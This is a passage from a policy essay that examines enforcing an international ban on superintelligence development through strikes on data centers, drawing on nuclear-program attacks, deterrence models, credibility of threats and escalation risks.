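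Suppose a developer divides a 100-day run equally among Epoch's 23 sites, and an attack destroys three of them on the first day. The remaining 20 can finish in about 115 days. To double the length of the run, the attackers would have to destroy 11 or 12 sites, which would take a sustained air campaign rather than a limited strike.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz consider fears about tracking decentralized training projects overstated, because only around a dozen companies own the data centers involved. This concentration of ownership is much more helpful to a regulator, who can give one order to a company with 20 sites, than to an air force, which would have to strike all 20.

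Some groups train models on scattered computers over the ordinary internet. Their largest runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations by December 2025, about a thousandth of the compute behind the leading models, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). All of those runs would be legal under MIRI's draft treaty if the groups reported them and accepted monitoring. But the compute used for this kind of training has grown about 20-fold a year. Epoch calculates that a network matching the peak power of Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, could perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, 20 times the treaty's limit.

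Epoch doubts that networks of computers in thousands of homes and offices will catch up with the leading AI companies this decade, because they can't gather enough chips. If such networks did catch up, bombing would be useless against them, and governments would need controls on the chips themselves.

### How falling compute needs shorten the delay

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that since 2012 better algorithms had halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months.

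This puts a limit on how long a strike can hold a developer back, even one that never replaces a chip. If the compute needed halves every *h* months, and a fraction *f* of the developer's chips survives, the developer can do the original run in the original time after

*h* × log₂(1/*f*) months.

With an eight-month halving time, a developer that loses half of its chips recovers in eight months, and one that loses three quarters recovers in 16. A developer that lost a site like Colossus 2 and had only one like Horinger left would need about 31 months to recover. It would need 19 months if the halving time were five months, and about four and a half years if it were 14 months.

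These figures probably understate the delay, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, and a company that has lost most of its chips can run fewer of them. It could still copy methods that others published. A ban that restricted research, as MIRI's draft does, would also slow this source of progress if the restrictions worked. AI that speeds up research would shorten the delay.

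A second strike would also be harder than the first. If the developer now needs only a quarter as many chips, its next project can fit in a smaller building that uses less power. Enforcers relying on repeated strikes would have to find smaller and smaller targets in a country with a strong reason to hide them.

### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

Governments have tried to stop nuclear programs by force several times, with very different results.

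Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources, including scientists who had worked on the country's nuclear program, to study the consequences. She found that before the attack Iraq had been drifting toward the ability to make nuclear weapons, without a firm commitment or an organized weapons program. The French-built reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it.

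The bombing ended that route and persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a secret program to enrich uranium. Enrichment was harder and slower, so Iraq lost time at first. But the new program had far more money and staff, and foreign intelligence agencies missed most of it. Iraq hid the work mainly in ordinary-looking buildings at scattered sites rather than underground. By the time of the 1991 Gulf War, Braut-Hegghammer concluded, Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a bomb. The war and the inspections that followed ended the program.

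Defenders of the strike can reply that Iraq might have had both a reactor and an enrichment program by 1991 if Israel had done nothing. Nobody can rule that out, but Braut-Hegghammer's evidence suggests that the attack created much of Iraq's determination to build nuclear weapons.

Syria is the strongest example of bombing stopping a nuclear program. In September 2007 Israel destroyed a nearly finished reactor that North Korea had helped to build at Al Kibar, in the eastern desert. Syria demolished the remains and put another building on the site. It is not known to have built another reactor, and a 2015 press report of an underground nuclear site near the Lebanese border was never confirmed. But Syria's program depended on a single reactor and on foreign help, and civil war began less than four years after the strike, so the bombing may not be the only reason Syria apparently never rebuilt.

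Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran removed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 machines there. American officials reportedly believed that the whole sabotage campaign had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a year and a half or more. Outside analysts found a smaller effect, because Iran replaced the machines and its output of enriched uranium kept rising. The main halls at Natanz were already underground, and Iran had begun building Fordow, another underground plant, before anyone discovered Stuxnet, so the worm did not cause Iran to move enrichment underground.

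In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and Israel killed more than a dozen nuclear scientists. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, but the Pentagon later said one to two years. Both figures depended on guesses about what Iran would do next. Before the attack Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and inspectors could not confirm afterwards where it was. Satellite images from the following months showed work continuing on a site near Natanz that is deeper underground than Fordow.

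The two countries attacked Iran again on February 28, 2026, and its nuclear program was again one of their reasons. The first attack, just over eight months earlier, was supposed to have solved that problem for years. It is too early to estimate reliably how much further the new strikes set the program back.

In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps compiled every case they found from 1941 to 2000 in which a state had attacked another's nuclear program or seriously considered it. Their statistical analysis showed that this was more likely when the two countries had fought before, when the target was highly autocratic, and when their foreign policies conflicted. In *Attacking the Atom* (2011), they found that bombing could delay a program, but not that it reliably ended one.

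The 2010 results suggest some caution about applying this record to AI, because states have mostly attacked bitter enemies, which had strong reasons to rebuild. A company or government only mildly interested in superintelligence might give up after one strike, or even after a serious warning, but a determined rival would probably behave more like Iraq or Iran.

### How far the nuclear comparison applies

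Bombing a reactor or a data center does not destroy the knowledge needed to rebuild it, so the damage lasts only if the equipment is hard to replace. A country without its own chip industry could not easily replace a large cluster, just as Syria could not easily replace the reactor North Korea helped it build. AI chips may be even easier to cut off than nuclear equipment, because so few companies can make them. Iraq built many of its own enrichment machines after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor, whereas even China is struggling to match Nvidia's chips.

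The Iraqi experience also suggests that an attack could make a government want the targeted technology more. A government that had let a company train large models without thinking much about superintelligence might decide after an attack that the technology was worth any sacrifice, and might then move the work from a known campus to a secret one.

Strikes on nuclear facilities are a misleading guide to how much time strikes on data centers would gain. A nuclear program takes years, and a delay of two years gives diplomats a chance to reach an agreement. A large training run takes months, and developers might need only one successful run. A bomb of a given design also always needs the same amount of enriched uranium, while the compute needed to train an AI model of a given capability keeps falling. Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would require, so enforcers could not be sure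 that a strike had left too few chips to build it.

Uranium is also a physical substance, so inspectors can find, weigh and remove a stockpile such as Iran's 440 kilograms. But a developer could copy a model's weights to drives in ten countries before an attack, and no inspection could prove that every copy was gone.

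## Whether the threat would be believed

A government tempted to break a ban has to predict whether enforcers would find the project in time, whether they would dare to strike, and whether a strike would work. If it doubts any of these, it may go ahead, and the enforcers must then carry out the threat or let the violation stand.

### A model of the violator's choice

Let *q* be the violator's own estimate of the chance that enforcers will stop its project. Three things all have to go right for the enforcers, so

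*q* = *d* × *w* × *s*,

where *d* is the chance that they detect the project in time, *w* is the chance that they are then willing to act, and *s* is the chance that their strike succeeds. Let *B* be what the violator gains by finishing and *L* what it loses if enforcers stop it, both compared with obeying the ban. Breaking the ban is worth (1 − *q*) × *B* − *q* × *L* on average. This is negative, and the threat deters the violator, when

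*q* > *B* ÷ (*B* + *L*).

Suppose the violator estimates the probability of detection at 0.8, willingness at 0.5 and success at 0.7. Multiplying these gives a *q* of only 0.28, so *L* has to be more than about 2.6 times *B*. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (2023) similarly calculates the expected penalty for a cyberattack as the penalty multiplied by the chance that the victim identifies the right culprit.

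In this example, perfect detection would lower the required loss to 1.9 times *B*, and strikes that never failed would lower it to 1.5 times *B*. Raising willingness from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower it more than either, to about the size of the gain. The three chances also affect one another, since a government is more willing to strike when its evidence is good and its weapons are likely to work.

*B* includes the violator's fear of losing control. If a government sees a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe ten times as bad as success would be good, *B* is negative and the government needs no threat to deter it. The model assumes that leaders care only about the average outcome. Cautious leaders might give up a project that would probably fail even if its average outcome was good, while leaders who feared a rival might take a worse gamble.

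### When obeying costs as much as defying

The model above treats obedience as free. The objection to MAIM by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND was that obedience costs a state its project, just as an attack would. If obeying costs *C*, and the state measures *B* and *L* from its position before anyone told it to stop, the threat works only when

*q* > (*B* + *C*) ÷ (*B* + *L*).

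If *C* equals *L*, as the RAND researchers suppose, the right-hand side is 1. Even if a strike were certain, the state would be no worse off than if it obeyed, so any chance of success makes defiance attractive.

How close *C* comes to *L* depends on what the enforcers demand. If they forbid only an intelligence recursion, a state that obeys keeps its data centers and can go on selling AI services, while a state that is attacked may lose both. A ban demands much more, but it also gives its parties supervised chips and their rivals' restraint, which a violator would lose along with its data center. If *B* equals *L* and *C* is half of *L*, *q* has to exceed 75 percent, compared with 50 percent if *C* is zero.

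Enforcers could also raise *L* by threatening things unrelated to AI. In the analysis for MIRI, David Abecassis argues that MAIM would drift toward such threats, because delay is too weak a penalty when winning might bring world dominance. This would make the regime more dangerous, because threats of punishment tend to escalate more than threats of denial. Abecassis has watched tabletop exercises in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both sides, but even missile strikes never halted AI development in this small sample.

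Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats can still slow, redirect and burden a project. Their argument is strongest on redirection. Suppose a recursion has a 28 percent chance of being stopped and a slower method only 5 percent, and *L* equals the gain from a successful recursion. The state will prefer the slower method if it offers at least 52 percent of that gain. A fairly weak threat can therefore change how a state pursues superintelligence. Pushing a rival toward a slower, safer method would be a partial success for MAIM, but the rival would still be violating a ban, which forbids every method.

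### Why the enforcer might hold back

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear retaliation believable. The red line is clear, everyone can see an attack coming, and the attacker is easy to identify. The victim's weapons would survive and almost certainly reach their targets, nobody is likely to lose control of them, and both sides understand all of this. They think Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) lacks the clear red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and they consider the other three doubtful.

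Since MAIM does not rely on retaliation, it depends less on identifying an attacker or having weapons that survive a first strike. But any threat is weaker if the target doubts that the attack would succeed or doesn't know what would provoke it.

A more serious objection is that the target can deter the enforcer. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the American government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider that before disabling an American AI project with malicious code, let alone a missile. Its leaders might rather risk American dominance later than nuclear war now. The United States could encourage this reasoning by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centers and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call that strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

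They also point to a bias toward the status quo. Governments today treat training an AI model as normal business and a missile attack on a data center as an outrage, and MAIM would require them to reverse both judgments. A ban could partly reverse them among its parties because they, unlike non-parties, would have agreed in advance that the training was forbidden and that force might follow.

Mazarr adds in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could also use it to prevent the attack, so the threat would be weakest when the enforcer most needed it. The number of targets is a bigger problem for a state trying to stop a rival's whole industry than for one enforcing an established ban, which might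 face only one or two forbidden clusters. But a state planning to break a ban could make its AI industry more resilient to discourage attacks, as Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend for America in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*.

### Delaney's 25 percent

In a December 2025 analysis for IAPS, Oscar Delaney broke the case for MAIM into three claims and estimated the chance of each, assuming the earlier ones were true. Delaney supposed that the United States was ahead and China was doing the sabotage.

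| Claim | Chance | A reason to believe it | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence | 70% | Automated research could turn a small lead into a huge one | Even superintelligence might not neutralize China's nuclear weapons |
| China attacks, delaying American AI by at least six months | 60% | China could not trust American promises of restraint | China might fear escalation, or expect to catch up by stealing models |
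| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | The American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance | Washington might think China was bluffing, as it has issued many empty "final warnings" |

Multiplying the three figures gives about 25 percent. Delaney describes the claims as largely independent, but the multiplication is valid even if they aren't, as long as the second figure is estimated assuming the first claim is true, and the third assuming the first two are. Those estimates are hard to make because, as Delaney acknowledges, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight back.

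An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose the United States would back down in 60 percent of cases, and China can tell which ones. If China attacks in 80 percent of those cases and 30 percent of the others, it attacks 60 percent of the time overall, as Delaney estimates. But the United States backs down in 80 percent of the cases where China attacks, which raises the final answer to 34 percent.

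The dependence could also go the other way. If superintelligence looks powerful enough to frighten China into attacking, Washington might be determined to fight for it. Suppose China attacks in 40 percent of the cases where the United States would back down and in 90 percent of the cases where it would not. China still attacks 60 percent of the time overall, but the final answer falls to 17 percent.

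Delaney counts the second claim as true only if the attacks cause a six-month delay, so the first two claims already imply a 42 percent chance of such a delay, whatever the United States does next. The 25 percent is better understood as the chance that the attacks cause this delay and the United States also gives up the race. That figure leaves out the best outcome for deterrence, in which the United States is so sure China would attack that it never races, and China never has to act.

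### How to make a threat believable

Governments need to do more than repeat a threat to make it credible. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, described how they can make it difficult for themselves to back down. Slantchev (2014), in *Credible Commitments*, sorts such methods into three groups: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk.

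A country can make its threat more believable by making it harder to back down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it and the enemy knows it cannot retreat. Laws can have a similar effect. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilize after an armed attack even without a government order, and to treat any order to stop as false. Countries that join the ban could pass laws that require them to respond to a violation. Automatic sanctions would be more sensible than automatic airstrikes, which would be reckless when most alarms might be false.

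A government can make backing down worse for itself by staking its reputation on a threat. In 1955 the US Congress passed a resolution on defending Formosa (now usually called Taiwan). Schelling thought its main purpose was to make retreat more humiliating, and so to convince China and the Soviet Union that the United States would fight. He also warned that such commitments lose value if a government makes too many of them. If enforcers threatened war over 17 unregistered chips, nobody would believe them, and their failure to act would weaken a later threat over 100,000 chips.

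West Berlin is Schelling's example of manipulating risk. The roughly 7,000 American troops there could not have defeated the Soviet army. But if the Soviets had killed them, the United States could hardly have ignored it, and neither side could have been sure of controlling what followed. International inspectors stationed at large data centers might play a similar but smaller role. A government would have to deceive or expel them before starting a forbidden training run, and an expulsion would be unmistakable. This would work only in countries that admitted inspectors.

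Berlin also shows how loopholes weaken a commitment. When the Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could read their obligations as not requiring them to knock it down, and they did. The draft treaty doesn't define "credible evidence". Governments might use the phrase to excuse a hasty attack, but they could equally use it to excuse doing nothing, and a violator may count on inaction.

Schelling distinguished deterring an action from compellence, his term for making someone stop an action that has already begun. Compellence is usually harder, because the threatener has to set a deadline and often move first, while the target has to back down in public. Telling a state not to build a large cluster is deterrence, while telling it to halt a training run on day 60 is much closer to compellence.

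The political scientist Reid Pauly reports in *When Do Threats Work?* that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts. States stronger than their targets have succeeded in compelling them only 36 percent of the time. These figures may understate the effect of a standing threat, since it is hard to count the projects that governments never started. They suggest that enforcers should make their threat before construction begins.

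### Assuring states that comply

"One more step and I shoot" gives someone a reason to stop only if they think stopping will save them. Pauly argues that coercers face an assurance dilemma, because steps that make their threats more believable make their promises of restraint less believable. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* similarly argues that power strengthens a state's threats but weakens its assurances, so powerful states need a reputation for restraint. In the model, a state that expects an attack even if it obeys will put *C* close to *L*, and hardly any threat will deter it.

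Libya agreed to give up its nuclear program in 2003. A common explanation is that the invasion of Iraq frightened Muammar Qaddafi into it, but Pauly finds that the invasion also deepened his suspicion that the United States and Britain would disarm him and attack anyway. The two governments spent months reassuring him. They privately showed him intelligence they already had on his program, so he would know that confessing would not give them new reasons to punish him. In 2011, American and British aircraft helped to overthrow him, and any government asked to give up its largest AI projects would know that.

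A threat can sometimes work without strong assurance. Iran scaled back its nuclear weapons work in 2003 under a severe military threat, even though no one tried to reassure it. But it made only partial concessions and moved some of its work underground.

Pauly recommends that coercers keep their demands separate, control allies who might attack even if the target complies, and tell the target what they know. MIRI's draft follows the first recommendation fairly well, since it forbids using an attack to change a government and requires the attack to end when the forbidden work ends. It follows the second badly, because any party may attack on its own judgment. If ten parties each had an independent 7 percent chance of acting, the chance that at least one would act is 52 percent. Having more possible attackers makes the threat more believable, but none of the ten could promise a compliant state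 that the other nine would leave it alone. The third recommendation would require enforcers to share intelligence with the state they suspect, which the draft does not require.

States that comply also need to know that their rivals won't build superintelligence and dominate them. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, cites Japan in 1941 as a country so desperate about its prospects that it started a disastrous war. Delaney suggests that the United States could build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a system without that rule, but doubts that it would accept such strict limits. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, which would mean giving up the threat of force.

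A ban with inspections offers better assurance than either proposal, because each state can check that its rivals have stopped too. Mueller adds that rewards tend to work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. A supervised supply of chips fits that description, provided the suppliers don't cut it off over an unrelated dispute.

### Small states and nuclear powers

The same threat could be quite believable to Arden, the invented country with 20,000 smuggled chips, but barely believable to a nuclear power. The values below are also invented.

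| | Arden | Nuclear-armed non-party |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of timely detection | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Chance that enforcers act | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the strike succeeds | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of being stopped, *q* | 0.65 | 0.03 |
| Loss needed to deter | 0.5 × *B* | 32 × *B* |

Arden has one large site, can't easily replace its chips and has few ways to retaliate. Its potential gain is also small, since 20,000 chips may be far too few for superintelligence. The nuclear power has many sites, but the main difference is that enforcers are afraid of it. Even if the enforcers detected every project and never missed a target, *q* would be only 0.1 and the required loss would be nine times *B*. They could hardly threaten a loss that large, because the nuclear power would doubt that threat too.

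Schelling observed that people readily believe a country will defend its own territory, while a threat to fight abroad takes work to make convincing. Enforcers who threatened to bomb a data center in Russia would be threatening to fight abroad, and Russia could easily persuade them that it might retaliate. When Soviet forces crushed the Hungarian uprising in 1956, Western governments stayed out. In Schelling's account, they thought a Soviet military response was likely enough that Hungary was not worth the risk, even though they didn't expect a war to hurt them more than it hurt the Soviet Union. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even an overwhelming industrial advantage would give a state little power to coerce North Korea.

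Yudkowsky would answer that if superintelligence kills everyone, an enforcer is defending its own territory wherever the data center is. That is a coherent reason to strike, and Slantchev shows that a threat can be credible even if carrying it out would hurt the target no more than the state that made it. But the target has to believe that the enforcer's leaders really expect extinction.

### The enforcer's own AI industry

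The enforcers would show most convincingly that they take the danger of superintelligence seriously by stopping their own largest training runs, which would mean giving up projects worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If a government keeps training ever larger models while threatening others, a rival will reasonably conclude that it wants to win the race.

Suppose a nuclear-armed state thinks an enforcer would be 50 percent likely to strike if it truly feared extinction and 2 percent likely if it did not. The state will then put the chance of a strike at about 45 percent if it is 90 percent sure the enforcer's fear is sincere, and at about 7 percent if it is only 10 percent sure.

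A state that kept racing while threatening others would also make its target less willing to yield. Delaney expects the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, but would be more open to a settlement if China accepted limits too. This is a serious weakness in Stokes's suggestion of American strikes on Chinese data centers.

An enforcing state with a large AI industry also gives the target something to hit in return. Mueller and his RAND colleagues suggest that a state losing the AI race might gladly sacrifice its own data centers to destroy a rival's more valuable ones, as a chess player would trade a rook for a queen. A ban would reduce this imbalance but not remove it, since the enforcers would still have valuable data centers running permitted AI.

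Stopping would not convince everyone immediately. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that foreign governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions, so a rival might assume the enforcer had moved its training to a secret site. Mutual inspections, as in the agreement by Scher and colleagues, should ease that suspicion between parties. A nuclear-armed non-party would have no inspectors at the members' data centers, so the members might have to invite some before it believed they had stopped.

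## How a strike could lead to a wider war

After an enforcer destroys a data center, the targeted country decides how to respond. Scher and colleagues' rule that an attack must end once the threat is gone applies only to the attacker. The targeted country's leaders may have just lost their most expensive building, and they won't know at first whether more missiles are coming.

### How a limited strike could grow

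The target could retaliate by destroying one of the enforcer's data centers. Trading one site for another might not end the exchange, because the losses could be very unequal. If the United States bombed Huawei's Horinger site and China bombed Colossus 2 in return, the United States would lose nearly 14 times as much computing power as China. Even if China considered that an equal trade, the United States would probably see it as a large escalation and respond. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that a state trying to deter attacks on its AI projects would probably have to threaten more than equal damage to the attacker's AI industry. If it carried out that threat, the exchange would start at a higher level.

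The target might also mistake the strike for the start of a general attack, because commanders can detect missiles before they know where the missiles will land. In January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a Norwegian research rocket, and officers feared that it was an American missile launched from a submarine. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before officers established that the rocket was no threat. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. An enforcer could reduce this danger by warning the target what it was about to hit, but this would also give the developer time to copy its model elsewhere.

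Some data centers also do military work. The US Defense Department buys cloud computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and a building that trains a forbidden model could also process satellite images or track military supplies. Destroying it might leave generals short of information just when they had to judge whether the attack was over. If the site helped to warn of nuclear attack, they might think the enforcer was blinding them before a bigger strike. A government could lower this risk by keeping military systems out of large training sites, but a government that expected an attack might deliberately put them together. Mueller describes a similar tactic of placing likely targets near civilians so that an attack looks more likely to escalate.

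An attack on a weak country can also bring in a strong one. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia in July 1914, and within about a week Russia, Germany, France and Britain were also at war. Some of the wealthy Gulf states that want large AI data centers have gained powerful protectors. In September 2025 Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defense agreement with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, and later that month President Trump ordered that the United States treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to its own security. An ally that had joined the ban might refuse to defend an illegal data center, but refusing would make its other promises of protection less believable.

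Burying a data center makes it harder to attack, but the construction itself may provoke an attack. An enforcer whose weapons can't reach the finished site can only attack it during construction. Israel faced this problem around 2012, when its defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran's nuclear program would enter a "zone of immunity" once enough of it had moved into the mountain at Fordow. Israel held back that time, partly because of American pressure. A deadline like this leaves less time for diplomacy and for checking the evidence. It also gives the owner a reason to build quickly and in secret, which makes the owner look guilty of violating the ban.

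### When leaders might choose to attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), a RAND study, examines whether the race for AGI might tempt states into preventive war. It assumes rapid technical progress and focuses on the political effects. It considers the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what losses it would bring, and whether leaders think a conflict is coming anyway.

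A large shift in power is dangerous because a rising state can't believably promise to behave well later. Suppose two rivals are dividing something worth 100 to each of them. The one that is stronger today could fight now and end up with 50, after subtracting its losses from the war. If it waits, its rival will become strong enough to leave it only 30. The rival could promise it 55 to avoid the war, and both might be better off, but nothing would make the rival keep that promise once it was stronger.

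Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarized a later version of the study in the newsletter *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025). He explains that the danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect change to be rapid and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a state that has fallen behind has time to catch up and less reason to fight.

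The risk of preventive war depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence, whether or not they are right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. That would make preventive war less likely, but it could also make them careless about losing control of AI. IAPS notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

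In RAND's crisis exercises, Predd and colleagues found that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response. That response would have required bypassing the US government's usual procedures, so a frightened government would lose the safeguard of having skeptical officials question the intelligence. Uncertainty can push leaders toward an attack, but RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a Spanish-language notice of another paper on preventive attacks, says it might also discourage them from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

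An attack is more tempting if it is likely to work. Bombing usually delays a project rather than ending it, and the RAND study suggests dispersed, hardened and redundant data centers to make attacks even less rewarding. Frelinger, Mueller and Mazarr build strategies around resilience so that states can avoid relying on threats. Under a ban, though, hardened and redundant data centers could look like preparation for cheating.

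A country that attacks risks retaliation, lost trade and the anger of other governments. Those risks might be modest if the target were Arden, the invented country with 20,000 smuggled chips, but a nuclear power could destroy the enforcer's own cities. In the passage Clark quotes, the RAND researchers say that leaders might still risk an attack if they expected a rival's AGI to put them at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them and thought they could keep the fighting limited.

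Leaders who think war is inevitable may prefer to fight while they are stronger. In 1914 many German leaders expected Russia to become much more powerful within a few years, and they wanted any war to come before then. The study also lists, as a motive for war, the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands without fighting. A government that expected to spend the next century obeying such demands might prefer to fight now.

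Burdette and Demelash analyzed three scenarios and concluded that war was unlikely overall, but that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A plausible reason is that a state with AGI would be attacking from strength to protect something it already had, while a state without AGI would be attacking a stronger enemy over a technology that might never arrive. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison about preventive "attacks" instead of preventive war. The change matters because a government could sabotage a data center or bomb it once without starting a war.

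Wargames suggest that the weaker side might attack too. Since 2019, academics have run Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as government leaders and company executives. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that saw themselves falling behind sometimes used military action to stop whoever was ahead from deploying radically transformative AI. This is weak evidence of how often real governments would attack, because players lose nothing by starting a war, but it shows that the idea occurs to people in that position.

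A ban that held would change these incentives, because no state would have to fear a sudden shift in power from a rival's superintelligence. But fear of an accident alone might lead its enforcers to attack a project that threatened nobody's position. The RAND study's finding that war is unlikely concerns rivalry over AGI, so it doesn't show how often a ban would lead to strikes. Miles Brundage, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, sees an important difference between threatening force over a breach of well-defined safety standards and a preemptive strike that happens partly because no such standards exist. A state that knew the rules would at least understand why it had been attacked, although a state that hadn't joined the ban might reject the rules and retaliate anyway.

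### Why nuclear powers can always raise the stakes

James Fearon, in the same collection, compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction. Before nuclear weapons, a major war was more like a wrestling match, which the larger, stronger or more skillful side could expect to win. A nuclear power that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the risk of a nuclear exchange, or use a few of its weapons, and its opponent must then outbid it by escalating further or back down. The side that cares more about the dispute can therefore win even with a weaker army.

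Enforcing a ban could lead to an unusually dangerous contest in which each side takes greater risks to make the other back down. The enforcer would think that everyone's survival was at stake. The target would think that its independence was at stake, and might suspect foreign powers of using a theory about AI as an excuse to cripple it. Both would be willing to risk a great deal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* draws a comparison with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles. Nuclear states might take a similar risk to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, particularly if they could see that its AI was already improving itself very rapidly.

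Fearon doubts that AGI would provide such an advantage against a nuclear power. To disarm a well-prepared one, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time, and it could never test the whole operation beforehand. Even a perfect missile defense would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city. Fearon concludes that the fear of a rival getting AGI first does not justify preemptive attacks.

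If that is right, there is much less reason to bomb a rival that keeps its AI under control. Yudkowsky's argument is little affected, because it is about AI that nobody controls. Fearon says he has no considered view on whether AI systems could themselves become a threat.

Mueller adds that leaders may attack if they believe a rival will soon be able to launch a disarming attack, even if such an attack is impossible. But Mueller thinks leaders choose wars rather than start them by accident, and the obvious harm from a war between great powers usually deters them. A small or deniable attack seems safer and is therefore harder to deter. Some attacks would be too small to provoke a nuclear response, but nobody can be sure in advance where the threshold lies, so planners could wrongly believe that a strike was below it.

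Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, even if AI improved its chances of success. He is more worried about an intense crisis in which each side wants to strike first because it fears the other is about to attack. An attack on a data center could start such a crisis even if neither government initially wanted a nuclear war.

### Two attacks on China that never happened

The United States and the Soviet Union each considered attacking China's nuclear program, and both held back.

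In July 1963 President Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate a nuclear test ban and to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear weapons program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials kept studying options, including air strikes and sabotage, but a 1964 State Department analysis found that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the political damage and military risks of an attack.

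On September 15, 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation, and Johnson accepted their view. They left open the possibility of a strike if war with China broke out for other reasons. China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium, so bombing the plant at Baotou where they suspected it was making plutonium would not have prevented the test.

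Soviet and Chinese troops fought over a disputed river island in March 1969, when China already had a small number of nuclear weapons. In August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked Chinese nuclear sites. The Nixon administration let Moscow know that it did not want a war. In September the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, met Zhou Enlai at Beijing's airport, where Zhou said that China would treat an attack on its nuclear sites as war. Border talks began in October. Historians still disagree about whether Soviet leaders ever intended to strike.

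The Soviet threats helped bring China to the negotiating table, but they did not stop its nuclear program, and they moved China closer to nuclear war. Chinese leaders suspected that the arrival of the Soviet negotiators might be cover for a surprise attack. Many of the leaders left Beijing, and the defense minister, Lin Biao, put the armed forces on high alert, reportedly including the nuclear missile force.

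In both cases, a superpower much stronger than China sounded out its main rival before acting and held back when it got no support. That is encouraging for stability among nuclear powers, but less so for the credibility of a ban. If the United States and China both joined the ban, they could agree in advance to strikes on other countries. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could get such an agreement from the other in the 1960s. But someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone will give little weight to the fact that the world lived with a Chinese bomb.

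### How Iran retaliated

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and Iran began firing missiles and drones at Israel the same day. Over the next 12 days, Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones, killing around 30 people. It responded with much more restraint to the United States, whose bombers struck three Iranian nuclear sites on June 22. The next day, after giving advance notice, Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar. The defenders shot down nearly all of them, and nobody was hurt. Iranian officials said they had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs. Trump announced a ceasefire within hours.

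This is one of the best examples of retaliation in kind ending a conflict instead of widening it. Both governments could claim to have answered the other, and neither had to kill anyone in the final exchange.

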